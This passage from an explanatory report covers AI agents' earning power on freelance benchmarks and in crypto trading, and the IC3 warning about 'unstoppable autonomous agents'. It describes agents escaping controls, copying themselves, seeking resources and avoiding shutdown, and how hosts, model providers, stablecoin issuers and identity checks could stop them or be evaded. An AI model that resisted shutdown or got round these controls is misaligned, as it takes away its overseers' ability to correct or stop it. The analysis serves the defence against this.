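The effect of scarcity varies across these studies. In Zhang and Shang's worlds, an energy shortage led agents to make gifts and loans. The outcome seems to depend on the model and on what the designer allows agents to do when they run short. The models in the 2025 study are now several generations old, so its attack rates are mainly of historical interest.

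### Is it getting easier for agents to earn?

OpenLife's agents had little chance of earning a living as freelancers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In early 2026, models closely related to those in OpenLife scored between about 1 and 4 per cent.

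Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. In November, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The 2.5 per cent figure, which Qu and colleagues cited in April as evidence that agents struggle to do paid work, is now badly out of date.

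According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the test contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average. A $600 fee would cover OpenLife's daily allowance for 40 days. If clients paid only for work of professional quality, and agents succeeded equally often on cheap and expensive projects, an attempt would have earned $15 on average in October 2025 and about $248 by November 2026.

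These sums leave out most of a freelancer's work. The test supplies the project, so the agent doesn't have to find a client, agree on a price or persuade anyone to trust it. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) say they expect progress on such tests to correlate with real usefulness, but that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

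Suppose an agent sends proposals to possible clients. Each proposal costs $f$ and wins a project with probability $w$, so finding one project costs $f/w$ on average. If the client pays a price $p$ with probability $q$, and an attempt at the project costs $c$, the agent makes a profit only if

$$qp>c+\frac{f}{w}$$

At the average price of $600 and the 41.3 per cent success rate, an agent that spent $50 on each attempt and $2 on each proposal would make about $98 per project if one proposal in 50 won a project. If only one in 100 did, the agent would lose about $2 per project, despite being just as good at the work.

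A success rate of 41.3 per cent also means that nearly six in ten clients receive work below professional standard. Some would demand refunds or leave bad reviews, which would lower $w$ for every later proposal.

Prices may not stay at $600 either. Professionals charged those fees when agents could do hardly any of the work. Once many agents can do a project, competition should push its price down towards the cost of running them. As scores rise, agents can therefore complete more work but could make less profit on each project. Qu and colleagues reply that an agent needs only one profitable niche, perhaps only part of the time. That seems right, but competitors can usually enter the same niche.

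Agents might avoid the problem of finding clients by trading cryptocurrencies, but there is little evidence that they do so successfully. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* describes a study of more than 1,900 crypto projects that advertise AI agents. Most platforms showed no clear evidence that agents were trading by themselves, although their tokens were together worth more than $3 billion. Token holders had lost $191.7 million overall. Qu and colleagues note that most existing agents with their own wallets depend on issuing novelty coins, so one change in a platform's rules could end their income.

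The Remote Labor Index shows that agents are rapidly getting better at assigned work, but in OpenLife, earlier agents did badly when they had to find work themselves. Repeating OpenLife with current models, and with full accounts of income and costs, would show whether agents' ability to find work has improved as quickly.

### The warning about unstoppable agents

The Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group with members at several universities, warned about such agents in June 2026. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines an "unstoppable autonomous agent" as one that nobody can shut down. Someone might release one deliberately, or an ordinary service agent might escape its controls and copy itself. The agent might also have a cryptocurrency wallet, social media accounts and other tools.

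Their reasoning starts from two findings. The length of the tasks that agents can complete alone has been doubling about every seven months, and in tests some models have copied themselves on the machine where they were already running. Allen and colleagues also argue that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources and avoid being shut down, because both help it reach the goal.

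On a public blockchain, no operator can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse its payments. An agent gets a bad reputation only after it has done harm, and an anonymous owner may not care about its reputation. Allen and colleagues therefore want limits built into the payment system, such as spending caps, limits on how often an agent can pay, and circuit breakers that suspend its permissions when its spending suddenly speeds up.

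Such limits would help an owner whose agent malfunctions, but they wouldn't stop a developer who wants to release an unstoppable agent unless the network imposes them on everyone. Allen and colleagues leave open who could detect and shut down such an agent when no single party has the authority to do it.

The warning is a short part of a broad survey that is cautious about the whole field. Ari Juels, one of the survey's editors, said in a notice from the University of Bern (2026) that combining cryptocurrency and AI naively can be "like soldering Jell-O". A year earlier, Marino and Juels (2025) argued in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that such access could create new ways for AI to cause harm, and called for more research on preventing them.

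### Who could still stop a self-funded agent

A wallet or an identity on a blockchain doesn't make an agent unstoppable, because the agent still has to run on a computer somewhere. Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built an agent on a test version of the Solana blockchain and charged it a running cost at every step. The blockchain rejected any attempt to replace the agent's neural network, but the agent's computations ran on an ordinary computer, and whoever operated that computer could halt or seize the agent. The agent also needed two restarts from its host during a run of 2.36 days.

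Identity checks are another obstacle. Allen and colleagues report that models can do many of the steps needed to copy themselves to outside machines but cannot yet complete the whole process, and that they struggle with identity verification in particular. Phone verification and CAPTCHAs also blocked OpenLife's agents until the researchers opened accounts for them, which shows that identity checks don't stop an agent with a willing human partner.

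Companies that supply language models have control too. Five of the six OpenLife agents depended on models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which could have closed their accounts. The sixth ran on a downloadable model, so no model company could have cut it off, but the owner of its computer could have.

Companies that issue digital dollars are a fourth point of control. Most agent payments use digital dollars because their value is stable. Allen and colleagues note that the two largest issuers, Circle and Tether, can freeze these currencies and do so when sanctions require it. An agent could hold another cryptocurrency instead, but swings in its price would make it harder to pay bills in dollars.

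Qu and colleagues answer that an agent can spread across several hosts and countries, and that some model and cloud services already accept cryptocurrency. They think central control can make self-sovereign agents rarer but can't eliminate them. They add that even a few could do a lot of harm, as early computer viruses did.

Even so, keeping these agents rare is valuable, and imperfect controls can do that by making the agents unprofitable. Suppose an agent makes $5 a day after costs and loses $200 in prepaid services and interrupted work each time a host removes it. It then has to survive 40 days between removals to break even. Qu and colleagues suggest measures that would add to such costs, including watching for unusual patterns in automated purchases of computing power and requiring human verification for sensitive services. They would also inconvenience ordinary agents whose owners are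 easy to identify.

Raising costs works best against agents that earn little. An agent that makes $500 a day from fraud could lose $200 of it and still have money to expand. Hosts and payment companies can't expect such an agent to run out of money, so they would have to find it by looking for the fraud.
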